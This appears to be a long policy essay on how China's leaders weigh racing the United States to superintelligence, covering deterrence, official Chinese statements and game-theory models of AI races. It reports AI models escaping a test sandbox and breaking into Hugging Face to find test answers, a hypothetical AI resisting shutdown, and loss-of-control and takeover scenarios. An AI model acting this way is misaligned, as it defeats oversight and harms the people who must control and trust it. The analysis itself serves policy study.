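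Breaking into Chinese computer systems would require a much smaller lead. An AI that found software flaws faster than Chinese engineers could fix them might get into power grids, banks and military communications and remain there until a crisis. China's government says the United States already does this. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry accused the US National Security Agency in August of preparing to disrupt the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time. The ministry was answering American accusations about Chinese hackers, so it had a motive to exaggerate, but its claim still indicates which kind of attack Beijing worries about.

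China could also lose any contest over Taiwan, even if the United States did nothing to China's nuclear weapons. An invasion fleet has to cross at least 130 kilometres of water, and it would have little chance of surviving if American AI could track every ship and guide a missile to it. If Taiwan then declared formal independence under American protection, Xi would have to choose between a war that China would probably lose and a humiliation that many in the Party would not forgive.

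Economic dependence would develop more slowly. Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first is more than eight times as large after a decade. China would have to buy the best medicines, machines and AI from the United States, on terms that Washington could change at will. Washington changed such terms abruptly in June 2026, when it put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models under export controls. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that some foreign governments began to doubt they could depend on the United States. Two weeks later, officials allowed Anthropic to supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). China,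 as a rival, could hardly expect better treatment than friendly countries. But its dependence would be permanent only if the United States could also stop it from building its own superintelligence later, for example by cutting off chips or threatening force.

The leaders' worst fear may be for the Party itself. Aschenbrenner imagines drones that threaten every opposing leader and official, and their families, with instant death. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, raises a less violent possibility. In it, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that some advocates of AGI expect it to provide tools for manipulating a rival's political system. The country's interests and the Party's could then diverge sharply. An American government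 with enough power over China might demand free elections and otherwise leave the country alone, which many Chinese people could accept but which would end the Politburo's hold on power.

### The same fears in Chinese sources

China's military worried about falling behind long before it worried about AGI. The government's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing generation gap in military technology. It also said that war was moving towards "intelligentized" warfare, the Chinese term for war in which AI does much of the sensing, targeting and command. Qi (2026), of Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI’s Military Applications* that both countries now regard AI as a key factor in the future military balance, and that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization". The army has been trying to buy the technology for this. CSET's *China’s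 AI Arsenal* (2026) accompanies a study of thousands of requests that the army sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024.

These sources are about winning, or at least not losing, the next conventional war, and they don't describe an AI that could disarm China overnight. The army may discuss that possibility in secret, but the terms it uses in public predate ChatGPT and would make sense even if superintelligence were impossible.

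State security officials come closer to saying that the first state to get a technology can hold other states back. *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the minister, Chen Yixin, accused certain countries of "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony". Chen was complaining about alliances and rules that shut out China's cyber industry, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on superintelligence. In April 2026 he wrote in *Qiushi* that military AI was becoming a key front in the technological rivalry between great powers, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026).

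By then Chinese officials had a specific American model to worry about. That month Anthropic announced Mythos, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, and declined to release it to the public. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* explains that Anthropic instead gave a version to several dozen organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair their systems before attackers found the same flaws. This gave American companies a head start. Chinese users can also install the repairs these organisations make to software used worldwide, but the organisations have little reason to check the Chinese-made systems that Beijing has been promoting to become more self-reliant.

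The first public reactions came from industry. Within days, the trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) reported that people in the industry were comparing Mythos to a nuclear weapon, and called it both a pressure and an opportunity for Chinese security firms. According to OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, made the same comparison in June and said that China needed its own version. He was partly making a sales pitch, since 360 would be an obvious candidate to build it.

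Officials seem to have shared the concern. In August Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that Beijing saw models such as Mythos as potential offensive weapons. OODA Loop's account of the report, *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi*, adds that officials questioned why Anthropic would not let China use the model for normal purposes. InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), says that Beijing planned no immediate action against Anthropic but was preparing sanctions and blacklists in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. Beijing also wanted to keep relations fairly warm before Xi's planned visit to the United States on 24 September.

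The public tone then became harsher. At the end of August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV accused Anthropic of bad behaviour. Before any substantive talks, it also demanded proof that American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Chen's September article warning of AI-generated "political rumors" named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen listed six dangers from AI, starting with the threat to political security. The others included American technology controls and AI's effects on military operations.

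Several of the feared losses therefore appear in official Chinese writing, most clearly cyber penetration. But the officials in Bloomberg's report wanted access to Mythos and prepared countermeasures, as they might with any powerful foreign technology. They did not behave as if the model were the first step towards permanent American rule. Their restraint is weak evidence that they were calm, though, because a frightened government with no good options might also try to keep a summit on track.

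### Would nuclear weapons still protect China?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes the most detailed argument that a nuclear power could survive coming second. His chapter in the RAND and Perry World House volume covers AI systems from current models to superintelligence. He starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and far fewer warheads than the United States, yet Washington can't safely invade it and has failed to make it disarm.

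Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome. If the United States tried to overthrow the Party, China's leaders would care more about the outcome than any American president would, as Kim Jong Un cares more about his own rule than American leaders do.

To escape this logic, the United States would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of China's weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If an attack had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9% chance of success, it would succeed only 37% of the time.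 Planners would improve those odds by adding backups. An AI might tell the president that the chance of success was 99%, but the president would have no way to check.

China could also make the attacker's task harder. It could deploy large numbers of decoys, disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, and use printed tables of random codes that no hacker could reach. To get past missile defences, it could use weapons that change course unpredictably or arrive from orbit, or smuggle small nuclear devices into American cities ahead of time. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge volumes of drugs past border guards, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Another suggestion, to put missile submarines in Qinghai Lake, out of reach of the American navy, is less practical because the lake is only about 30 metres deep.

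The most serious objection is that China might not have time to build these defences before the United States was ready to strike, because an intelligence explosion might last only months. The United States would also need time to build its drones, sensors and interceptors in factories, which are hard to hide, but a software attack could come much faster. Fearon replies that disabling China's command system would probably work only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. I would be less reassured by this if American conventional forces were already in position around China.

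 That short period of paralysis could be long enough for them to act.

Fearon also sets some capabilities aside, and admits to having no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a country's nuclear forces. The chapter reasonably treats the persuasion of whole populations as fanciful, but compromising a few dozen officers is a much smaller task.

The defences would also carry a political risk. Foreign analysts believe China keeps most of its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which helps the leadership control them. Hidden weapons, and missiles that need no further orders after launch, would give individual officers more independence. A leader who has just purged his top general might hesitate to allow that, although this is speculation.

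Even if deterrence holds, it can prevent only some of the losses. A threat to use nuclear weapons is believable if the Party's survival is at stake, but not if China has lost access to American software. Taiwan falls in between. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. This would help protect the Chinese mainland, but China would be the exposed attacker if it invaded Taiwan.

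The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* rejects the deterrence argument altogether. It holds that the first mover's advantage in AGI would be so large, and so "fatal for the loser", that the threat of mutual destruction would no longer restrain either side. But this follows only if the winner could neutralise the loser's nuclear weapons, and Fearon disputes that it could.

### Would the winner be far enough ahead?

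Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, question whether the winner would get a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that the advantage may depend on the size of the lead rather than on reaching a particular level of AI. For example, an AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but not a rival at level 29. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics could delay their production. The country that is behind can often catch up with fewer resources than the leader needs to advance, and it may be able to copy, steal or sabotage the leader's work.

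An intelligence explosion could undermine this argument by turning a small delay into a large gap. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the first generation takes the United States 12 months and build times keep halving, and that China follows the same schedule three months behind. After 21 months, the United States has completed three generations and China two. Less than three months later, the United States has completed seven and China still has two. Shortages of chips and electricity might stop this acceleration well before that, but they would probably slow China first.

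Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that an intelligence explosion would also make loss of control more likely, and that no state would have a decisive advantage if control were lost. This is a good reason for Americans not to race, but it gives China's leaders no reason to feel safer, because an AI that had escaped American control could be as dangerous to them as one the US government controlled.

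The paper's table of payoffs shows the same asymmetry. Doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, but the state that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, the worst result in the table. The numbers only rank the outcomes, but on this ranking coming second could still be very bad, even if winning is worth less than its advocates think.

### What the leaders believe about second place

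Nobody can settle these disputes before superintelligence exists, so China's leaders would have to act on a belief about the winner's advantage, meaning how much better off the first state to build it would be than the second. RAND has modelled the decision to race as a trade-off between this perceived advantage and the perceived risks. Similarly, Mueller argues that leaders who wrongly believed a rival was about to disarm them might attack, even if Fearon were right that disarming them was impossible.

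Mueller also suggests two reasons why Beijing might tolerate an American lead. China's leaders might expect to follow quickly and put the technology to better use, which is close to Chan's reading of their views. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. China's history could support either patience or alarm. China tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, 19 years after the United States, and the Party stayed in power throughout. But American nuclear threats in the 1950s were among the reasons Mao wanted a bomb so badly.

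There is little public evidence of what China's leaders currently believe. In a May 2026 article in *Qiushi*, Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research institute, repeats Xi's position that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. The article shows that the leadership considers the stakes high, but not that it thinks a loss would be permanent. Chen's warnings are more specific, but they concern hacking, subversion and foreign technology controls, all of which a government can resist while it catches up.

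The leaders' decision to limit imports of Nvidia's H200 chips also suggests that they thought they had years to catch up. Most plausibly, at least until early 2026, they thought that an American lead would hurt China but that China could recover. Mythos may have changed some minds since then. Xi has not said publicly what he thinks China would lose by coming second.

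## What would superintelligence threaten inside China, whoever built it?

Winning the race would protect China's leaders from an American superintelligence, but their own could still threaten them. The Party could lose power if nobody could control the AI, if ideas spread that it couldn't police, if mass unemployment made people angry enough, or if a laboratory, ministry or faction controlled the system. The first three dangers could also reach China from abroad if the United States alone built superintelligence.

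### An AI that no one controls

Elon Musk says he warned senior Chinese officials that a superintelligence built in China could end up running the country in place of the Party, and that they took the point seriously. He met several ministers on a visit in the late spring of 2023, and described the conversation that July in a Twitter broadcast with two members of the US Congress. Musk is the only source for this conversation, and his large car factory in Shanghai gave him a reason to present Beijing as sensible. There is little sign that the warning changed policy. China's internet regulator had published its draft rules on generative AI in April, before the visit, and the final version in July was softer. Both versions covered services offered to the public, not superintelligence.

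Musk's argument is still a good one. The Party rules through people who obey it, such as officials, police officers and soldiers. If an AI ran the payment system and military communications and stopped following orders, those people would control little. The Party's inspectors can deal with a disloyal minister by detaining him, but that wouldn't work on software that had copied itself to computers abroad.

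Party publications disagree about whether this could happen. In June 2026 *Red Flag Manuscripts* (红旗文稿), a sister journal of *Qiushi*, printed an essay by Yang Jianlei, a computer scientist at Beihang University. Yang calls AI a "production tool" in the Marxist sense, an extension of human labour and intelligence with no consciousness or values of its own. He warns that confused ideas, including panic about machines replacing people, could lead to strategic misjudgement. But an AI doesn't need consciousness to escape control. The power-grid AI in the earlier example resisted its engineers only because shutdown orders interfered with its task. Yang also says that machines are turning from passive tools into agents that perceive and decide, which makes it less reassuring to call them tools. A month later *Qiushi* published a commentary under the pen name Wen Ping, titled "Let Technology Forever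 Remain a Tool of Humans", which sounds more like a demand than a description.

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had already argued in People's Daily (2026) that superintelligence might not remain a tool. In a January exchange with Peng Fei, one of the newspaper's commentators, he said that the usual way of giving an AI human values, which is to train it to produce the kinds of answers people rate highly, would probably fail for superintelligence. Zeng thought a country might build the first superintelligence without foreign help, but could not make it safe for everyone without international cooperation. He would rather slow down a little than risk disaster. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) presented the exchange to foreign readers a month later under the heading "Better slow than sorry". In July Zeng told a forum in Beijing that there had always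 been a risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction, according to Guancha's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). His argument is evidently acceptable to the Party's newspaper, but a scientist's opinion doesn't commit the government to anything.

The first version of the internet regulator's AI governance framework, from September 2024, already listed the risk of AI escaping human control. Officials got a real case to cite in July 2026, when two OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material about the test. On *Qiushi*'s website, Zhong Yan compared them to a student who climbs out of the exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers. Zhong called loss of control a real risk and blamed America's light regulation, but rejected the idea that people should stop developing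 AI. CCTV News' *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, an official at the internet regulator, cited recent incidents of this kind and said the risk of extreme loss of control needed close attention. Two weeks later the regulator released a new version of its framework, which names loss of control as a core risk. Martin notes that the framework is guidance, not law. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) adds that Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers were warning about.

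*Qiushi* itself went furthest on 16 November, warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post notes that some may read the article as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, since it doesn't call for slowing down. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发, the term translated here as "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "intelligence burst", which could be only a surge in ability. But the article's warning about AI with conflicting goals describes loss of control under either translation.

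Both readings can be right, because Sheehan's is about what the Party's journal will print and the other is about what officials have to do. The article appeared three days before Xi met President Trump, so its intended audience may have been partly American. Within China, an official who wanted limits on self-improving AI could now cite *Qiushi*, but could cite only general requests from Xi, such as his call in July to keep AI "safe and controllable".

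### Ideas the Party cannot police

In a September article, state security minister Chen Yixin put political security first among six AI risks. He described the mass production of political rumours, through fake recordings, AI-written posts and automated accounts, as "cognitive warfare" against China. His article also indicates how much text the Party has to police. AI products had more than 500 million users in China by June, and Chinese models were processing over 140 trillion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). That is about 280,000 tokens per user, or roughly a long novel each, every day. Much of this text presumably passes between computer programs, but no human staff could check even a small part of it.

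Censors can remove a banned post fairly easily once they have seen it, because software can search for copies. AI makes this harder. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes a fear of persuasive, varied and apparently human writing produced on an industrial scale. A million accounts could make the same accusation against a Politburo member, each with different wording and a different personal story. Censors would need their own AI to recognise the posts as related, and would then delete some genuine complaints by mistake.

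In all of this, the danger comes from people, and none of Chen's six risks is an AI with goals of its own. The closest is the fifth, which covers opaque algorithms, poisoned data and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible for an automated decision. Halter's *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026) concludes that the Party worries most about its control of politics. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) similarly argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is people using AI to tear society apart. This is a fair reading of Chen, whose ministry exists to find hostile forces, but it fits the internet regulator less well, which warned about losing control of AI in the same month.

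Superintelligence would add a problem that Chen doesn't mention, because a system that advised China's leaders might draw conclusions that the Party forbids. Chinese companies already train their chatbots to give politically acceptable answers, and researchers at Fudan University have built a test of how well they do it. ByteDance's Doubao-Pro scored best, according to The Strategist's *To win the AI race, China aims for a controlled intelligence explosion* (2024). A chatbot can do its job while avoiding Chinese politics, but a system that advised the leadership would need an accurate account of the famine under Mao and of why the Soviet Communist Party fell. The leaders could keep such a system to themselves, but then the rest of the country would lose much of the system's economic value.

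Zeng's idea of a safe superintelligence is even more awkward for the Party. He told *People's Daily* in January that a superintelligence might be self-aware, and that it would be safer if it developed moral intuition and empathy by itself than if people merely instilled rules from outside. Such a system might refuse to help jail a peaceful critic, which suggests that an AI could be safe for humanity and still be disloyal to the Party. Zeng did not draw that conclusion, and could hardly have done so in that newspaper.

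The Party may be able to tolerate some leaks of censored information. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that the Party's censors have never aimed to suppress everything. Food scandals, corruption and miscarriages of justice regularly cause national uproar online, and the censors try to keep each episode from becoming part of a lasting memory of resistance. By that standard, an AI that sometimes told users the truth about 1989 would be a nuisance, but a much less serious threat than one that helped millions of them to organise.

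### Mass unemployment

The accounting firm PwC has estimated that AI and related technologies could displace about 26% of China's jobs over two decades. With about 730 million people in work, that is roughly 190 million jobs. The Strategist warns that such losses would threaten the Party's implicit bargain with the people, who accept its rule in return for rising living standards. But PwC also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed, for a net gain of about 90 million. Superintelligence would undermine the forecast of a net gain, because AI could do the new jobs too. It might also displace people much faster than PwC estimated.

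The Party has survived mass layoffs before. State companies laid off more than 25 million workers around the turn of the century, and protests broke out in the industrial north-east. But private firms were growing fast and hired many of the laid-off workers. More recently the leaders have looked less secure. In late 2022 protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper against the Covid lockdowns, partly out of frustration with the economy. The government dropped most of the lockdown rules within weeks. After youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, officials temporarily stopped publishing the figure.

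Job losses rank low in official warnings about AI. According to CCTV News, Wang Lihong listed five risks and mentioned falling demand for traditional labour at the end of the fourth. Chen's list has no separate entry for job losses. In a companion essay to Yang's, Wang Xiaowei expects some occupations to disappear and the social structure to be reorganised. Under the AI Plus programme, officials still have instructions to spread AI as fast as they can. The leaders seem to think the economy will adapt, as it did before.

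If the state controlled the superintelligence, it could in principle tax or own most of what the machines produced and pay everyone an income. The greater danger would come if people lost their jobs before these payments began. China could not avoid that danger by leaving superintelligence to others. If American factories became far cheaper to run, Chinese exporters would lose customers and their workers would lose jobs anyway.

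### Whoever controls the system

If Yang is right that AI is only a tool, the Party has to worry about who controls it, because an obedient superintelligence would be as useful to someone plotting against the general secretary as to the general secretary himself.

In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the leaders had to find commanders who would. Anyone planning a coup has the same difficulty, since thousands of people must go along with it and any of them might refuse or talk. Because automated weapons and police systems would not refuse orders, they would make it easier for the leaders to put down a revolt, but also easier for a small group to replace the leaders.

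The group might come from a private laboratory, whose engineers could hide secret instructions in a system that nobody else fully understood. The Party has moved against technology companies over much smaller threats. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how it halted the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, investigated the ride-hailing company Didi and gave state bodies seats on some company boards. A laboratory with a working superintelligence might have the means to resist the state, which none of these companies had.

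A ministry could also become too powerful. China's ministries compete fiercely, and in 2020–22 the internet regulator overtook the science ministry as the main authority over AI. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. His ministry would probably gain influence from such a system, though he may be right that China needs one. Xi has reason to be wary of strong security officials. Zhou Yongkang, who oversaw domestic security until 2012, received a life sentence in 2015. Sun Lijun, a former vice-minister of public security, received a suspended death sentence in 2022 after the Party accused him of building a political clique.

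Xi could keep the final controls in his own office, but he can't inspect the system himself. He would have to trust the few engineers who could, and they would be obvious targets for his rivals. No senior Chinese official has discussed this problem in public. Any claim that it already affects decisions is speculation, though the Party's treatment of Ant and of its own security chiefs suggests it would.

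### When the Party tightens control

Despite these fears, China's leaders have not consistently kept strict limits on AI. Singer and Sheehan find that Chinese AI policy has swung between control and growth since 2017. Leaders loosen the rules to help companies grow when they feel behind in technology, and reassert control when they feel strong.

| Period | How leaders saw China's position | Economy | AI policy |
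|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Behind the United States | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment and few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or even ahead in some fields, such as facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 after a weak 2020 | A crackdown on technology companies, and rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind again, after ChatGPT and US export controls | Growth of 3.1% in 2022 | Softer rules and more help for companies |
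| Since early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Faster adoption and promises of new AI rules |

Even China's internet regulator, which is responsible for censorship, loosened its draft rules on generative AI when the leaders thought China was falling behind. The April 2023 draft required all training data and answers to be true, accurate, objective and diverse, which no developer could have achieved. Chinese scholars published objections, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The July version adopted many of the scholars' suggestions.

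Only three phases have been completed, and they don't show whether confidence or the economy matters more, because the two mostly moved together until 2025. That year, as Singer and Sheehan note, confidence rose while the economy stayed weak, so the current phase is a better test. The results so far are mixed. Official warnings became much stronger in 2026, which fits a confident government tightening control, but the new framework isn't binding and the AI Plus targets remain.

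China's leaders have loosened controls before and tightened them later, as they did with Ant and Alibaba. If the pattern holds, they would relax their controls just when they feared losing a race to superintelligence. That would be very dangerous if an AI escaped before they tightened them again, because they could not then restore control.

### Would the Party refuse to build it?

AI is one of the Party's best instruments of control, so the Party's attachment to control doesn't rule out its building a system it might not be able to control. The Ideas Letter traces how the state moved from street cameras in the 1990s to databases that combine people's movements, spending, contacts and political views. In Xinjiang, officials fed such data into a system that sorted people for imprisonment, indoctrination or surveillance. By some estimates, the campaign that began there in 2016 put up to a tenth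 of the region's 11 million non-Han people in detention camps. The political scientist Minxin Pei calls China a "sentinel state", which tries to find and neutralise threats before they form.

China's surveillance state still depends on people to interpret what its cameras and databases collect. A superintelligence could read every message and notice that laid-off miners were planning a march before they had agreed on a date. It could also tell the leaders what local officials were hiding, such as false growth figures or a disease outbreak. Leaders who wanted to stay in power indefinitely might find this very attractive.

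China's leaders also have some reason to think they can control a dangerous technology. In 2000 President Clinton compared Beijing's attempts to control the internet to nailing Jell-O to a wall. The Party built the network and the censorship system together, and ended up knowing far more about its citizens than before. Its leaders may expect to manage superintelligence the same way. But the comparison could mislead them, because a superintelligence, unlike the internet, might have goals of its own and try to outwit the people controlling it.

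Chen's article is probably the best evidence that the Party would not refuse to build superintelligence. He has as much reason as anyone in the government to fear what AI could do to Party rule. Yet in Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a strategic industry and wants to use China's ability to mobilise resources nationwide to develop it, with security as the minimum requirement. The regulator's exemption for models that a laboratory keeps to itself also suggests that the Party would not refuse, because a government that wanted to prevent superintelligence would regulate the training of such models first.

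Refusing to build superintelligence would also give the Party little protection if the United States went ahead. An escaped American AI could reach Chinese computers, American models could spread forbidden ideas, and cheaper American goods could put Chinese people out of work. Refusing would largely remove only the danger of a Chinese faction seizing a Chinese superintelligence. The leaders could instead reduce that danger by putting Party officials inside the laboratories, dividing the access codes among rival agencies, or keeping the system away from the army until they trusted it.

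So the fear of losing power is more likely to affect how China builds superintelligence than whether it does. Each of those precautions would take time, and a country that was behind might feel it had none to spare. The leaders would probably give up superintelligence altogether only if they believed that nobody could control it and that the United States would hold back too. The *Qiushi* article suggests that people inside the Party can at least discuss whether superintelligence is uncontrollable.

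## When does it pay the side that is behind to race?

China's leaders would have reason to race if racing improved their chance of winning by enough to outweigh the added danger. Whether it does depends heavily on what the United States is doing. Researchers can work out how heavily by using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. They have modelled the AI race this way since at least 2013, but usually with two equal rivals or from the point of view of the side that is ahead.

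### Two kinds of dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Higher numbers in this table are better, and only their order matters.

| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | China 3, US 3 | China 0, US 4 |
| China races | China 4, US 0 | China 1, US 1 |

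China does better by racing whatever the United States does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the United States holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the United States races. American leaders face the same numbers, so both states race and each get 1, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Promises don't help, because each side would gain by breaking its own.

In a trust dilemma, each state prefers to hold back if it is confident that the other will. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate it with these payoffs:

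| | United States holds back | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China holds back | China 10, US 10 | China 0, US 2 |
| China races | China 2, US 0 | China 1, US 1 |

If the United States holds back, racing now gives China a payoff of only 2, while joint restraint gives it 10. If the United States races, China should still race, because racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it 0. China's choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks American restraint is. If that probability is p, the expected payoff is 10p for holding back and 1 + p for racing, so China should hold back when p is above about 11%. If joint restraint were worth only 3, China would need to be more than 50% confident that the United States would hold back.

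The two games differ only in whether a side does better by racing alone than when both sides hold back. Most of the differences in the models' results come from different assumptions about this.

### Cutting safety to catch up

The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

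A laggard in this model makes the race more dangerous even though it never wins. If both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ, the laggard can overtake only by setting its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. The leader can prevent this only by setting its own safety so low that undercutting it isn't worth the risk. That level is Δ/e, where e is the enmity between the teams. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the chance of disaster to 60%. Once Δ is as large as e, the laggard is no threat and the leader can be completely safe.

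The teams take more risk when they know each other's capabilities, because a leader that can see a close rival behind it is less careful. With two teams, full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

Enmity measures how bad defeat is compared with a disaster. If both governments feared an uncontrolled AI much more than they feared defeat, enmity would be low and the race would be safer. For example, if defeat were only a fifth as bad as a disaster, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for the leading team to be completely safe. The paper doesn't cover enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success.

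### When restraint makes sense

Supporters of an American race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue from these premises that a race could lead to war, loss of control and a dangerous concentration of power inside the winning country.

The danger of war comes from the side that is behind, which might attack before the leader could disarm it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this only if one of three things were true. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its progress, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough that it need not risk an attack,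 but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. A smaller gap would therefore make China less likely to attack but lead both countries to take more risks with safety.

The same premises also imply that the technology is more dangerous. An AI able to overpower every army would be extremely dangerous if its developers lost control of it. It would also have to improve extremely fast to stay ahead of all rivals, which would leave engineers little time to develop controls. If progress were slow enough for good safety work, China could probably keep up, and it would lose less by coming second. The winner's advantage and the risk of losing control would therefore tend to rise together, which weakens the case for racing.

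This is a good argument for a joint agreement, but it gives China no reason to stop first. Restraint can easily fail, as in one of the paper's examples, where the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, so building is the smaller risk. A Chinese leader with the same beliefs about the United States would build too. With those figures, each side would hold back only if it thought the other was less than 10% likely to cheat.

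Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give an explicit rule. In their RAND model, two equal states each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate. The first to reach it receives A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A state that keeps the normal pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Accelerating is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

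(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by the extra value of winning. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%, it comes to 0.3 × 8 = 2.4. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4 and a trust dilemma if it is above. But if the rival has already accelerated, c makes no difference because both states bear it anyway, so neither has a reason to be the only one that slows down, however great the danger.

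In a second version, AGI can arrive in any of many rounds, and both states earn money from ordinary AI until it does. With c set to 1, a state gains 1.4 by accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 10% per round, restraint is stable as long as a state earns about 0.16 more per round at the normal pace than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, the state must earn 1.4 more. A government that thinks AGI is distant therefore has good reason to focus on useful products, as Beijing does now, but it might race once AGI looked close.

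Sabotage makes restraint harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that mutual sabotage is the equilibrium of a one-round game between the United States and China, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and AI with the wrong goals.

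*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, gives a simpler rule. It assumes that nothing changes if neither side builds superintelligence, and that a side that builds it alone either wins, or loses control and dooms everyone. Each side should then hold back when the other does if the chance of doom is above 1/(1 + k), where doom is k times as bad as winning is good. The threshold is 10% when k is 9 and 50% when k is 1. The title is too strong, because below the threshold the race is still a prisoner's dilemma, as the post explains.

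The threshold in the post doesn't depend on how bad defeat would be or on who is more likely to win, so it would be the same for China as for the United States. That would help anyone negotiating a pause, but the result follows from assuming that a state that builds alone is certain to reach superintelligence first.

### The laggard's thresholds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give the two sides different chances of winning, which makes their model the most useful one for China. Each state either races or pauses. The model has five quantities:

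- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead. It is 0 if the two are level.
- Uncertainty, σ, is how much the result depends on things other than capability. If σ is close to 0, the more capable side almost always wins.
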